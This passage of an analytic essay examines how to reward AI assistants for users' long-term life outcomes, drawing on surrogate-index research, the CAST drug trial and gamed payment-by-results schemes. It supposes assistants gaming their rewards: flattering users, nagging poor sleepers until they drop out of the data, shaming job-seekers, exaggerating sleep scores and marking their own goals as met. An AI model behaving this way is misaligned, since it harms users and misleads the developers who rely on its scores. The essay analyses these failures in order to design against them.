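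They named exceptions, including one that resembles flattery: changes to the quality of content, whose early effects are more likely to reverse. When Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of the comparison group by three months. Measuring for only three weeks would have favored keeping the trashy videos. Both platforms measured their own use, so even their long-term results are weak evidence of how users' lives went.

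Windows can also be too short within a single conversation. In simulations in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), choosing each reply for its own score sometimes produced replies that were acceptable individually but harmful over five turns.

### Predicting the long run

Researchers can use early results to predict the final one. Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements, or surrogates, into a surrogate index. They fit a model that predicts long-term outcomes from early measurements, using a group of people for whom both are known. They then apply the model to everyone in an experiment whose long-term outcomes are still unknown, and compare the average prediction in the treated and untreated groups. If an assistant raises employment in the first six months by 2 percentage points, and each of those points predicts an increase of half a point over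 the next nine years, the estimated long-term effect is 1 point.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on the job programme. Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group in the late 1980s. They hid Riverside's long-term results, built the prediction model from 13,725 people in three other places, and compared its estimates with the true effect of 6.4 points.

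| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so the running average overstated the long-term effect for years. The index came close to the long-term effect after six quarters, which is much better than waiting nine years but still a long time for a company that replaces its model every few months. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the index doesn't measure whether the jobs suited them.

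The method assumes surrogacy, which means that once researchers know a person's early measurements and background, knowing whether she received the treatment does not help predict her long-term outcome. In symbols, W ⊥ Y | S, X, where W is the treatment, Y the outcome, S the early measurements (the surrogates) and X the background. Roughly, the treatment may affect the outcome only through the surrogates. Researchers can't test this without the long-term data that the method is meant to replace. Athey and colleagues had those data, and found that three calendar quarters or fewer of early measurements were not enough for the assumption to hold.

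The link between surrogate and outcome also has to be the same in the experiment as in the older data, and training tends to break it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. Sending everyone a notification every seven days would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, if attending interviews predicts finding work, an assistant could fill a user's diary with interviews for jobs she has no chance of getting.

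Some evidence suggests that choosing actions by their predicted outcomes can work. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used six months of payments and reading habits to predict the long-term revenue from about 45,000 subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, and chose who should get a discount based on those predictions. This rule did about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power, although Yang and colleagues could rule out large losses. But the system could only choose who got a discount, whereas an assistant that can write anything could invent many new ways to keep a reader subscribed for six months.

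Even when used only for evaluation, a prediction of long-term effects can miss some of them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions at Netflix based on a surrogate index, which predicts long-term effects from two weeks of data, with decisions based on results at two months. The decisions agreed in 95% of 200 tests, but most tests showed no clear effect at either point. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% also passed at two months, and the index missed 35% of the changes that passed at two months.

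### Healthier readings, more deaths

A heart-drug trial shows how badly a surrogate can fail even when every reading is accurate. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Patients first tried the drugs while a portable recorder counted their extra beats, and the trial then randomized only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989) reports that 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients met this condition. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate.

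Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

The drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, so surrogacy failed even though nobody had tampered with the recorders or pressured the patients. An assistant rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to recommend the drugs, and its reward would have stayed high as patients died. The researchers discovered the harm only because they counted deaths in two randomly assigned groups.

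*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't cover. Developers would likewise have to recheck a surrogate for each new group of users, whether it had worked or failed before.

### Scoring an unfinished conversation

Anderson and colleagues' idea is to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. This prediction is also a surrogate, based on early measurements from the conversation. Suppose a model estimates at the start that a user has a 60% chance of being in work by June. The estimate rises to 62% after the assistant improves her CV, then falls to 61% after a digression. The developer can reward each reply by the change it produces in the estimate, here +0.02 and −0.01. If she gets a job, the remaining +0.39 arrives in June, after the conversation has ended.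 The three rewards add up to 0.40, the difference between the outcome (1) and the first estimate (0.60).

This greatly reduces the noise, because the cousin and the warehouse affect only the part that arrives in June. Adding such differences to a reward is called potential-based shaping. Under standard assumptions it doesn't change which behaviour is best, as *TRACE* (2026) notes in discussing credit for long tasks.

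That guarantee holds only if the real outcome stays in the sum. A developer who can't wait until June may train on the predictions alone, and then the assistant learns to raise the prediction. If the prediction model has learned that people who end a chat sounding confident are more likely to find work, the assistant can earn reward by making users sound confident, and flattery is one of the easiest ways to do that.

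Current work avoids much of this difficulty by choosing outcomes that occur within the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward when a customer buys something or says a problem is solved. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), a language model scores each candidate strategy by forecasting how the dialogue would end under it. A developer can check such forecasts when the conversation ends, but has to wait months to check one about employment.

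### Users who leave

Missing data can create an effect where there is none. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users have jobs and 400 don't. If 16 of the 400 stop answering, the employment rate among the rest is 600 out of 984, or 61.0%. The assistant appears to have raised employment by one percentage point, an effect that would take 38,400 people per group to detect. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the false result look more certain.

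*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a six-week trial of the heart drug lorcainide against a placebo, in which deaths removed patients from the outcome data. By the sixth week, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on the placebo. The patients who died had no recordings, so the arrhythmia results excluded them. Among patients whose recordings were still available, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The trial's researchers concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia.

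An assistant can affect which users stay in the data. A user who sleeps badly may get tired of hearing about it every morning and take off her wristband, which removes her short nights from the average. Gazi and colleagues note that poorly delivered health prompts can lead people to remove an app altogether. If the reward counts only the users who remain, an assistant can raise it by nagging the worst sleepers until they quit, much as an employment programme can improve its figures by selecting clients who are easy to place.

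Developers could score missing users as failures, but this penalises the assistant when someone leaves because she has found a job and no longer needs it. It also rewards the assistant for keeping people on the app, which brings back the incentive to maximise use. Official records are better because a payroll entry doesn't depend on whether someone still has the app, so developers can count everyone they originally assigned to each version, including those who left in the first week.

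### Outcomes as an audit

Developers can instead use life outcomes only as audit measures. They would randomly assign consenting users to the new version or the old one and compare the two groups' outcomes a year later. Random assignment spreads other influences, such as a relative's help or a new warehouse opening nearby, about evenly between the groups, so developers don't have to work out which conversation caused an outcome.

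A measure is much less exposed to gaming when it is used for audits than when it is used as a reward. Training makes many small adjustments towards whatever raised the score, so it tends to find weaknesses that nobody anticipated. An audit gives only one comparison per version. If shaming job-seekers gets more of them into work, the audit doesn't train the assistant to shame them more. The assistant might still shame people for some other reason, and an audit of employment alone would record that as a success, so developers would also need to check other outcomes, including how people feel.

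Some of the pressure returns if developers choose between versions by their audit results. If 20 equally good versions were each tested on 38,400 people, chance alone would put the highest scorer about half a point above the average. A developer who released the highest scorer each time would be training on the audit very slowly, and partly on noise. Testing that version again on new people removes the false gain.

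By the time an audit finishes, the company may have replaced the assistant. Audits are still useful for checking whether the faster measures used in training predict anything that matters. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this, though each one withholds a possibly better product from some users.

### Privacy

To reward an assistant for improving users' employment, a developer would have to link users' conversations, including what they wrote about their marriages, to their payroll records. Anderson and colleagues discuss the objection that measuring outcomes at scale may encourage intrusive data collection or surveillance. They reply that follow-up should be opt-in, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They also argue that companies already train on engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives without anyone auditing the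 results. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't settle how much data a company should hold.

Limiting data collection is much easier for an audit than for a training reward. To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer needs only a total for each. A tax office could take two lists of people who had consented and return the number employed on each, so the developer would never see anyone's record. A training reward requires matching each person's outcome to the replies they received.

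Requiring consent reduces the number of users an audit can include. An audit that can detect a 1-point difference needs 76,800 volunteers, so if 2% of users agree, the assistant must have 3.84 million users. Assigning people at random after they have agreed keeps the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for those who refused. People who have just lost their jobs may be especially reluctant to share their payroll records, and they are also among those the assistant's advice could affect most.

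## Programmes paid by life outcomes and how they were gamed

Governments have paid organisations by results for decades, using the kind of official records that a developer might one day use to reward an assistant. Job-training agencies have earned money when their clients found work, hospitals have lost money when patients were readmitted too soon, and English councils have claimed payments when children stopped missing school. In Britain, such schemes covered at least £15 billion of public spending when the National Audit Office reviewed them and called them hard to get right, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog expresses concern at payment by results schemes*. Many schemes were gamed in ways that didn't require changing how clients felt.

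### Job training and the date of exit

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 620 local agencies in the United States trained people on low incomes. The federal government defined the performance measures, including whether trainees had a job when they left the programme. Each agency had a benchmark, adjusted for the mix of people it enrolled, and agencies that did well could earn extra funds. The system gave no bonuses to individual staff.

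Agencies had some say over when a trainee officially left. A trainee who found a job could leave the same week, while one without a job could stay enrolled for about three months in case they found one. Suppose an agency needs 60% of its leavers to be in work, and it has 57 trainees with jobs and 43 without. If it records all 100 exits, it scores 57% and misses the target. If it holds back five of the people without jobs, it scores 57 out of 95, or 60%. It can record those five exits the next year, when it may have more successes than it needs.

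Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. They also tested whether this strategic reporting took time and resources away from useful work, and found that it harmed the programme's true goal.

Outsiders usually can't see gaming directly. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke therefore compare how well a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after rewards are tied to it. The correlation should stay about the same if people respond only by doing better work, and fall if they find ways to raise the measure alone. It fell in data from a public-sector organisation.

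The JTPA measures had another problem that honest reporting would not have fixed. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run effects. In a later book chapter, they give one reason. A trainee who goes back to school will probably work and earn less for a while, even if she is better off for it later. An agency judged on jobs at exit therefore has a reason to steer her towards a shop job instead.

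According to *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, staff also learn a measure's weak points through daily experience with it, so designers should expect to keep revising the rules.

### Easy clients and hard ones

An agency paid for every client who finds work can earn money from people who would have found work anyway. Selecting these clients is called creaming, or cream-skimming. Taking the payment for enrolling clients who are hard to place and then doing little for them is called parking.

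The UK's Work Programme paid outside providers to find jobs for long-term unemployed people. Its designers tried to prevent creaming and parking by dividing claimants into nine groups, based on the benefit each person had been receiving, and paying different amounts for job outcomes in different groups. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) found that both practices remained common. Budgets were tight, targets were ambitious, and each group included very different people. Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of Work Programme, research suggests* (2013) reports that many providers regarded the practices as an unavoidable consequence of payment by results.

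A made-up example shows why nine prices weren't enough. Two men are in the same payment group, and the provider earns £4,000 for each one who gets a job. Coaching costs £500 per person. It would raise the first man's chance of work from 30% to 50%, which is worth £800 to the provider, and the second man's from 5% to 10%, which is worth £200. The provider coaches the first man and parks the second, even if the second has been out of work for ten years and needs the job more. A higher price for the whole group would help the second man only if it reached £10,000.

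In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke found the same limit in a large American job-training programme. When the rules made it more rewarding to serve a demographic group, caseworkers enrolled more people from it, but the extra people they chose had weaker prospects than the group's other members. They concluded that such incentives reduce selection between groups but leave room for it within them.

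But Heckman and colleagues' 2002 study also found that cream-skimming in the JTPA led to only small efficiency gains or losses. This makes sense if training raised everybody's earnings by about the same amount. Picking easy clients would then have made the agency's figures look better without wasting much training, though it could still have been unfair to the people turned away.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch providers as their contracts moved towards full payment by results. Providers selected clients and gamed the contracts, but this had little effect on job placement rates. Full payment by results, which rewarded finding people jobs, seems to have increased placements among people who were easier to employ, though the jobs did not last longer. They note that such distortions led some governments elsewhere to return to fixed payments or take the work back from private providers.

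### Surgeons and hospitals

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons could improve their rates by operating better or by turning away patients whose risk was higher than the adjustment accounted for.

The economist David Dranove and colleagues evaluated the report cards in a 2003 paper, using national records of elderly patients at risk of heart surgery. They found that the report cards led providers to be selective about which patients they treated, but also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Overall, the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients.

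Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's official risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in three years. Some of the fall may have come from better surgery, but Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out in 1995 that hospitals had started to record more risk factors for their patients, which lowers the adjusted rate even if the same number of patients die. The state's figure also covered only people who had the operation, so it left out the deaths of patients whom every surgeon had refused. Dranove and colleagues counted patients whether or not they had surgery, so their study could detect harm that the official rate missed.

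The evidence on hospital readmissions is less settled. Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals by up to 3% if their patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Hospitals can reduce readmissions by planning discharges more carefully, or by being slower to readmit patients who need a bed. Readmissions fell, but Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found in 2018 that deaths soon after discharge had risen faster than earlier trends predicted among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, though not among those with heart attacks. In the same year, Rohan Khera and colleagues found no change in the trend in deaths when the government announced or imposed the penalties.

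Both teams used Medicare records, and few people dispute dates of death. The teams disagree about how many people would have died without the penalties.

### Steps without walking

Some insurers and employers reward people for the step counts on their wristbands. In 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu demonstrated in their project *Unfit Bits* that people could collect steps while sitting down by clipping a tracker to a metronome. The project doesn't show how many policyholders do this.

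Workplace rewards can also look successful without any cheating. In a study published in 2019, Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif randomly assigned nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees to a wellness programme with paid rewards or to a comparison group. The employees who chose to take part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits before the programme began, so comparing them with non-participants would have credited the programme with this difference. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups showed that the programme increased health screenings but had no significant effect on medical spending or other health behaviour.

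### A success rate of 99%

England's Troubled Families programme reported near-total success based on real records, but it changed very little. After riots in 2011, the government promised to "turn around" the lives of 120,000 families by 2015. Eligible families typically had trouble with crime or antisocial behaviour, a child missing school, and an adult on out-of-work benefits, though some qualified with two of these if the council had other grounds for concern.

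Councils could claim up to £4,000 per family. According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), the share that depended on results grew each year.

| Year | Paid when the council took on a family | Largest payment for results |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | £3,200 | £800 |
| 2013–14 | £2,400 | £1,600 |
| 2014–15 | £1,600 | £2,400 |

A family counted as turned around if an adult moved off benefits into continuous work for three or six months, depending on the benefit. It also counted if it met all the targets that applied to it: each child had fewer than three exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over three school terms, antisocial behaviour had fallen by 60% over six months, and youth offending had fallen by a third. Councils didn't have to show that the improvement lasted.

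Bate and Bellis (2019) give the final figures in *The Troubled Families Programme (England)*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Councils reported turning around 116,654 of 117,910 families (99%), and 132 of the 152 councils reported a success rate of 100%. Only 11,921 families qualified through continuous work.

The independent evaluators compared families on the programme with similar families outside it. They linked official records covering about a quarter of the families, and interviewed 495 families who had started about nine months earlier and 314 who were just starting. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) found no consistent evidence of an effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare twelve to eighteen months after families joined.

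These results are compatible because the payments counted every family that met the criteria, while the evaluation estimated how many would have met them anyway. Day and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what they call outcome churn, in which families move in and out of trouble. Some had already found work or sorted out a child's absences by the time a council contacted them. Suppose a family has a 30% chance of meeting the criteria in any half-year without help, and that each half-year is independent. Over three years, its chance of meeting them at least once is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A council that kept checking its databases could claim for most such families without visiting them.

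Critics said that some councils did roughly that. Bate and Bellis cite Stephen Crossley of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, who was concerned that councils were using database matches to justify claims for changes that families might have made themselves. Lambert's opinion piece mentions a television investigation that found councils had claimed for large numbers of families who never saw a keyworker. Public Finance's *MPs slam DCLG’s claimed savings under Troubled Families programme* (2016) reports that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that councils had gamed the system. Nursery World's *Success of troubled families programme over emphasised say MPs* quotes the committee's finding that some councils had tried to move families through quickly, "potentially at the expense of reduced quality of support".

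The official success rate also had an odd denominator, which was each council's target rather than the number of families it had worked with. The government had estimated each council's number of families from population and deprivation figures, then asked the council to find and turn around that many. The economist Jonathan Portes, one of the evaluators, remarked in 2015 that Manchester had a target of 2,385 families and had met it exactly. The government had encouraged councils to work with more families than their target in case some didn't improve. If a council worked with 3,000 and claimed for 2,385, its real success rate would be about 80%, but the official table would show 100%. By December 2014, councils had worked with 129,124 families, well above the 117,910 in the official total.

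False claims were a smaller problem. Councils declared their own results, and officials checked a sample from each, 2,367 claims in all. They found 115 of these (5%) to be invalid, and councils found another 214 when they went back over their files. Stricter checking would have caught the invalid claims, but not a claim for a family whose child really had returned to school for reasons unrelated to the council.

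Families on the programme were more likely than the comparison families to feel positive about the future and confident that their worst problems were behind them. Payment didn't depend on these feelings, so councils had little reason to inflate them. The families may have valued a keyworker who listened, or they may have been more optimistic than their circumstances justified. Neither their feelings nor the 99% figure was evidence that children were attending school more.

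The evaluation's data were poor in places, and its comparison for one measure of school attendance was unreliable. About 70% of the families interviewed were still receiving help, and Day and colleagues acknowledge that benefits might have appeared later. But they would have expected at least some early movement towards work, and there was none. They also suggest a better rule, which is to pay only if results are significantly better than those of a comparable programme, as the government had already done in an English pilot on reoffending.

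### Evidence on the other side

The second phase began in 2015 and covered up to 400,000 more families. Most councils were still paid by results. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) again compared families in the programme with a matched group outside it, and this time found several effects.

| Outcome | On the programme | Comparison group |
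|---|---|---|
| Children in care, 19–24 months after joining | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Adults given a custodial sentence within 24 months | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Juveniles given a custodial sentence within 24 months | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Adults claiming Jobseeker's Allowance, 19–24 months after joining | 9.3% | 10.5% |

The programme led to eight fewer children in care per 1,000, and care is expensive, so the ministry estimated that every £1 spent on the programme brought £2.28 in benefits. The ministry found no clear effect on employment. It was evaluating its own programme, though outside researchers advised it.

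Payment by results may not have caused these gains. The second phase also gave most councils and their partners £200,000 a year to reorganise their services, and the evaluation didn't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the money or the keyworkers. The evaluation does show that a programme can keep a flawed reward and still help people, provided staff are doing something useful.

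In the first year and a half, more children on the programme than in the comparison group were under child protection plans, but the difference had disappeared by 19 to 24 months. The ministry suggests that keyworkers were uncovering needs that nobody had noticed. If councils had been paid for keeping the number of plans low, the early difference would have counted as a failure, and they would have had a reason not to look for such needs. An assistant rewarded for a low count of diagnoses would have a similar reason not to tell a user to have a lump examined.

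The programme, later renamed Supporting Families, ended in March 2025. Staff interviewed for IFF Research's *Supporting Families Spend Evaluation* (2026) valued the shared records, which helped them find families and coordinate support, but complained about the targets. Staff at one council described families who had improved greatly in most respects but for whom the council received no payment because one small area stayed below the threshold. Goal-attainment scaling, which scores progress in steps against a person's own targets, would give partial credit in such cases. A staff member at another council said the council spent more on people who tracked outcomes than on the families.

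### Which routes the cases took

| Case | What people did | Route of influence | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTPA job training | Delayed the exits of jobless trainees | Choose what gets measured, by choosing when | Harm to the programme's true goal |
| Work Programme | Concentrated on easier clients | Choose who gets measured | Creaming and parking remained common |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Avoided sicker patients; recorded more risk factors | Choose who gets measured; possibly alter the record | Worse health among sicker patients |
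| Readmission penalties | May have kept out patients who needed a bed | Push the person towards the indicator | Disputed |
| Step rewards | Clipped trackers to moving objects | Alter the record | Possible, but of unknown frequency |
| Troubled Families, first phase | Claimed for families who improved by themselves; made some invalid claims | Choose who and when; alter the record | No consistent effect on the main outcomes |

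Most of the cases in the table involve selection, which takes little effort, is often within the rules, and leaves each individual record true. Altering records is riskier because an auditor can catch it.

Pressure on clients appears in only one of these cases, and researchers disagree about whether it did harm. It may have been rare, since staff who see clients only occasionally have limited power over their lives. But it is also the hardest kind of gaming to find in official data, since a payroll record doesn't show why someone took the job. The cases are therefore weak evidence that objective indicators protect people from pressure.

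### How far an assistant resembles an agency

Gaming could be either worse or easier to control with an assistant than with a job centre. JTPA money went to organisations and reached individual staff only indirectly, yet agencies still responded to it. Training adjusts an assistant on the scores of its own replies, so the link between reward and behaviour is much tighter. A trick that one agency found had to spread by word of mouth or be rediscovered elsewhere, whereas an assistant that learns one can use it with millions of users from the day of release.

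Caseworkers also care about their clients, and this can work against a bad incentive. At a JTPA centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, the economists James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber found in the 1990s that staff favoured the applicants who were hardest to place, although the performance standards encouraged the opposite. An assistant may behave decently because of its earlier training, but training on a new reward changes the same parameters that produce this behaviour. However, an assistant has no budget to protect and no wish for a lighter workload, so it has no reason of its own to neglect a difficult client.

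An assistant can't usually choose its users, but it can choose how hard it tries with each of them. Larger rewards for success with difficult groups would help only partly, as higher payments did in the job programmes. Those payments were based on which benefit someone used to receive, but an assistant can learn from a conversation that she drinks, has missed two interviews and has a brother who might offer her work. It would have far more information about who is likely to succeed than the reward formula uses.

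Timing is easier to deal with. Agencies could exploit exit dates because they recorded the exits themselves. A developer can set the measurement date when a user enrols, for example 180 days after enrolment. An assistant that marks its user's goals as met is like a council declaring its own results, except that no chief executive has to answer for the claims.

Unlike most of these programmes, developers can also randomly withhold a new version of the assistant from some users before anyone starts, instead of looking for similar people for comparison afterwards. In the churn example, 88% of the families in both groups would improve, so the assistant would get no credit. But jobs that people took under pressure would still count in its favour, as they would in an audit of employment alone.

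Nobody recorded what job-centre advisers said to their clients, but an AI developer can search its conversation logs for threats or shaming, including conversations with users who later appear as successes. The search needs care, because the filter that Williams and colleagues tested often missed subtler manipulation.

Courty and Marschke's correlation test would also be simpler to run for an assistant than for a government agency. Before training, a developer could measure how closely users' step counts correlate with an audit measure, such as performance in a supervised fitness test, then measure this again after several months of rewarding the assistant for users' step counts. If the correlation has dropped from, say, 0.5 to 0.2, step counts have become a poorer guide to fitness, and the developer should find out why before rewarding them any further.

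## Surveys and paired measurements: how indicators compare with what people report

Courty and Marschke's test requires an initial correlation. For most of the candidate indicators, researchers have measured one by recording a fact about people's lives and asking the same people how that part of life is going. Most of these correlations (r) are between 0.1 and 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so r = 0.3 corresponds to a share of only 9%.

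### Sleep

*Actigraphic estimates of sleep duration* (2026) compared 195 adults' reports of their sleep with at least five nights of readings from a wrist movement sensor. All had reported sleeping less than seven hours. The two measures correlated at 0.31, and the sensor recorded an average of 29 minutes more sleep than participants reported. Nearly half of the group slept seven hours or more according to the sensor. Part of this gap comes from how the study selected participants, because it excluded anyone who slept six hours but believed it was eight.

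In *An Investigation into the Strength of the Association and Agreement Levels*, 225 adolescents instead overestimated their sleep. They reported an average of 575 minutes a night, while their sleep diaries showed 531 and wrist sensors 449. A constant error doesn't lower a correlation. If every teenager overstated their sleep by exactly two hours, reports and recordings would correlate perfectly, and a developer could still use the reports to see whose sleep had improved.

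People's sleep ratings match recordings better when they rate a single night than when they rate a longer period. *Better Sleep in a Strange Bed?* describes 60 South African women, 21 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, who slept in a laboratory. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, had almost no correlation with how they rated their usual sleep (−0.08, on a scale where higher scores mean worse sleep), but its correlation with their rating of that night was −0.43. In *Objective sleep quality predicts subjective sleep ratings*, healthy volunteers recorded their brain activity at home for a week, and the recordings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their ratings. *The Polysomnographical Meaning of Changed Sleep Quality* suggests that ratings of longer periods match less well because people asked about the past month answer partly from how tired, low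 or anxious they feel.

The recording can also be wrong, since wrist sensors can count lying still as sleep. In an older study of 36 people with severe insomnia, described in *Past, Present, and Future of Multisensory Wearable Technology to Monitor Sleep*, the sensor's estimate of total sleep time differed from the laboratory's by 49 minutes on average, and it was usually too high. Doctors diagnose insomnia from what patients tell them, so a good wristband reading doesn't rule it out.

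This error could penalise an assistant for good advice. A standard treatment for insomnia tells people to get out of bed when they can't sleep. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy* suggests that the sensor may become more accurate as patients do this, because it stops counting their wakeful hours in bed as sleep. Recorded sleep could then fall while actual sleep stayed the same or improved, and an assistant rewarded for recorded sleep would score lower for recommending the treatment.

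Sleep readings can change how people feel. In a 2018 study, Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia invented feedback from a wrist device. Those told they had slept badly felt less alert and more tired during the day than those told they had slept well. The effect may depend on the person or on what researchers ask about. *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, a pilot study of healthy sleepers, found that false reports of poor sleep changed neither their mental arousal at bedtime nor how they reported their sleep. Still, an assistant that reports a sleep score each morning may be able to change a user's mood without changing her sleep. If it were rewarded based on her mood, it would have a reason to exaggerate the score.

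### Contacts and loneliness

The number of people someone knows is a poor guide to how lonely they feel. *The association between feelings of loneliness and the number of social relationships* (2026) found a correlation of −0.13 between the two among 2,821 German adults without depression and −0.23 among 1,221 with depression. *Prevalence and correlates of loneliness, perceived and objective social isolation*, a representative German survey during the Covid-19 pandemic, found an association of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, between being lonely and being objectively isolated.

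How closely the number of contacts tracks loneliness also depends on the type of loneliness. Among 283 students in *The Structure of Social Networks*, the number of close contacts correlated at −0.36 with social loneliness (the lack of a wider circle of friends) but only −0.12 with emotional loneliness (the lack of someone very close). An assistant rewarded for a user's number of contacts might therefore help someone who has just moved to a new city but do little for a widow.

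*Quality over Quantity* (2025) defines loneliness as distress at a gap between the relationships people want and those they have. A count of contacts measures only the relationships they have, so two people who each see one friend a week get the same count even if only one of them wants more. The studies of adults and students also relied on people's own counts of their contacts, so they don't show how well phone records would indicate loneliness.

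### Work and income

Unemployed people rate their lives lower than their lost wages alone would explain. *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) used a US telephone survey in which about 1.2 million people rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. After adjustment for household income, education, marital status and other differences, unemployed people's ratings were roughly 0.12 points lower, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

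People who lose their jobs may already have been less satisfied than others. In a 1998 paper, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann accounted for this by tracking the same German men over several years. The men's satisfaction dropped sharply when they became unemployed, and lost income explained only a small part of the drop.

Any average for employed people mixes those in good jobs with those in bad ones. A 2018 study by Tarani Chandola and Nan Zhang followed about 1,100 unemployed British adults and measured their chronic stress using biomarkers, which are measurable signs of bodily processes. Those who moved into poor-quality work had higher levels of chronic stress than those who stayed unemployed. The job-seeker who takes night shifts two hours from home may be in the same position.

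Research on income shows how a rating scale can make wellbeing seem to level off when it is still rising. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that daily mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. He, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data and concluded in 2023 that mood levelled off only for about the unhappiest fifth of people. The earlier questions were too coarse to measure differences among people who were already fairly happy.

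### Health and survival

One way to test self-ratings is to see whether they predict death. Haring, Feng and colleagues (2011), in *Self-perceived quality of life predicts mortality risk better than a multi-biomarker panel*, followed 4,261 people in north-eastern Germany for an average of 9.7 years, during which 456 died. Self-reported quality of life predicted death better than the biomarkers did, and the two together predicted it best. *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality* reports that in UK Biobank, a large British health study, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death among men and the third strongest among women.

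Self-ratings of health seem to predict death partly because they summarise things a doctor could measure. When rating their health, people draw on their diagnoses, symptoms, medicines and what they are still able to do. *Self-rated health in individuals with and without disease* notes that the rating adds less as the number of objective measures in a study grows. According to *The role of inflammation in the relationship of self-rated health with mortality*, once researchers allow for a wide range of such measures, usually only people with the very worst self-ratings still have a higher risk of death. In most studies ratings predict death independently of records, but how much they add depends on how good the records are.

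*Self-rated health in late adolescence* also cites research on interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation. People with more of it rated their health worse, but when one person's level changed, their rating didn't change with it. Training rewards an assistant for changes in a user, so a developer needs evidence that a rating and a record change together in the same person, which comparisons between different people don't provide.

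An assistant trained to raise these ratings could also weaken their link with survival, as training can with any surrogate.

### Reading a weak correlation

A weak correlation may mean that one measure is full of error, that both are, or that they measure different things. The standard formula for the first two possibilities is

r_observed = r_true · √(a · b),

where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures. A measure's reliability is how well it correlates with itself on repetition, as long as the thing itself hasn't changed. Life-satisfaction answers given two weeks apart correlate at about 0.6, as Oswald and Wu mention. Suppose a sleep rating is equally reliable, a wristband has a reliability of 0.7, and the true correlation between felt and actual sleep is 0.5. Researchers would then observe 0.5 × √0.42 = 0.32, about what the 195 short sleepers produced. A true correlation of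 0.32 between two flawless measures would look exactly the same.

Repeating both measurements helps to separate these explanations. If each measure gives similar results when repeated but the two disagree with each other, they are probably measuring different things, as a contact count and a loneliness questionnaire appear to do. Shared errors can instead raise the correlation. For example, a user who reads her wristband's sleep score before rating her night may repeat it, which makes both measures look more accurate than they are.

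Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show which measure is the better guide to a good life.

### Satisfaction and sunshine

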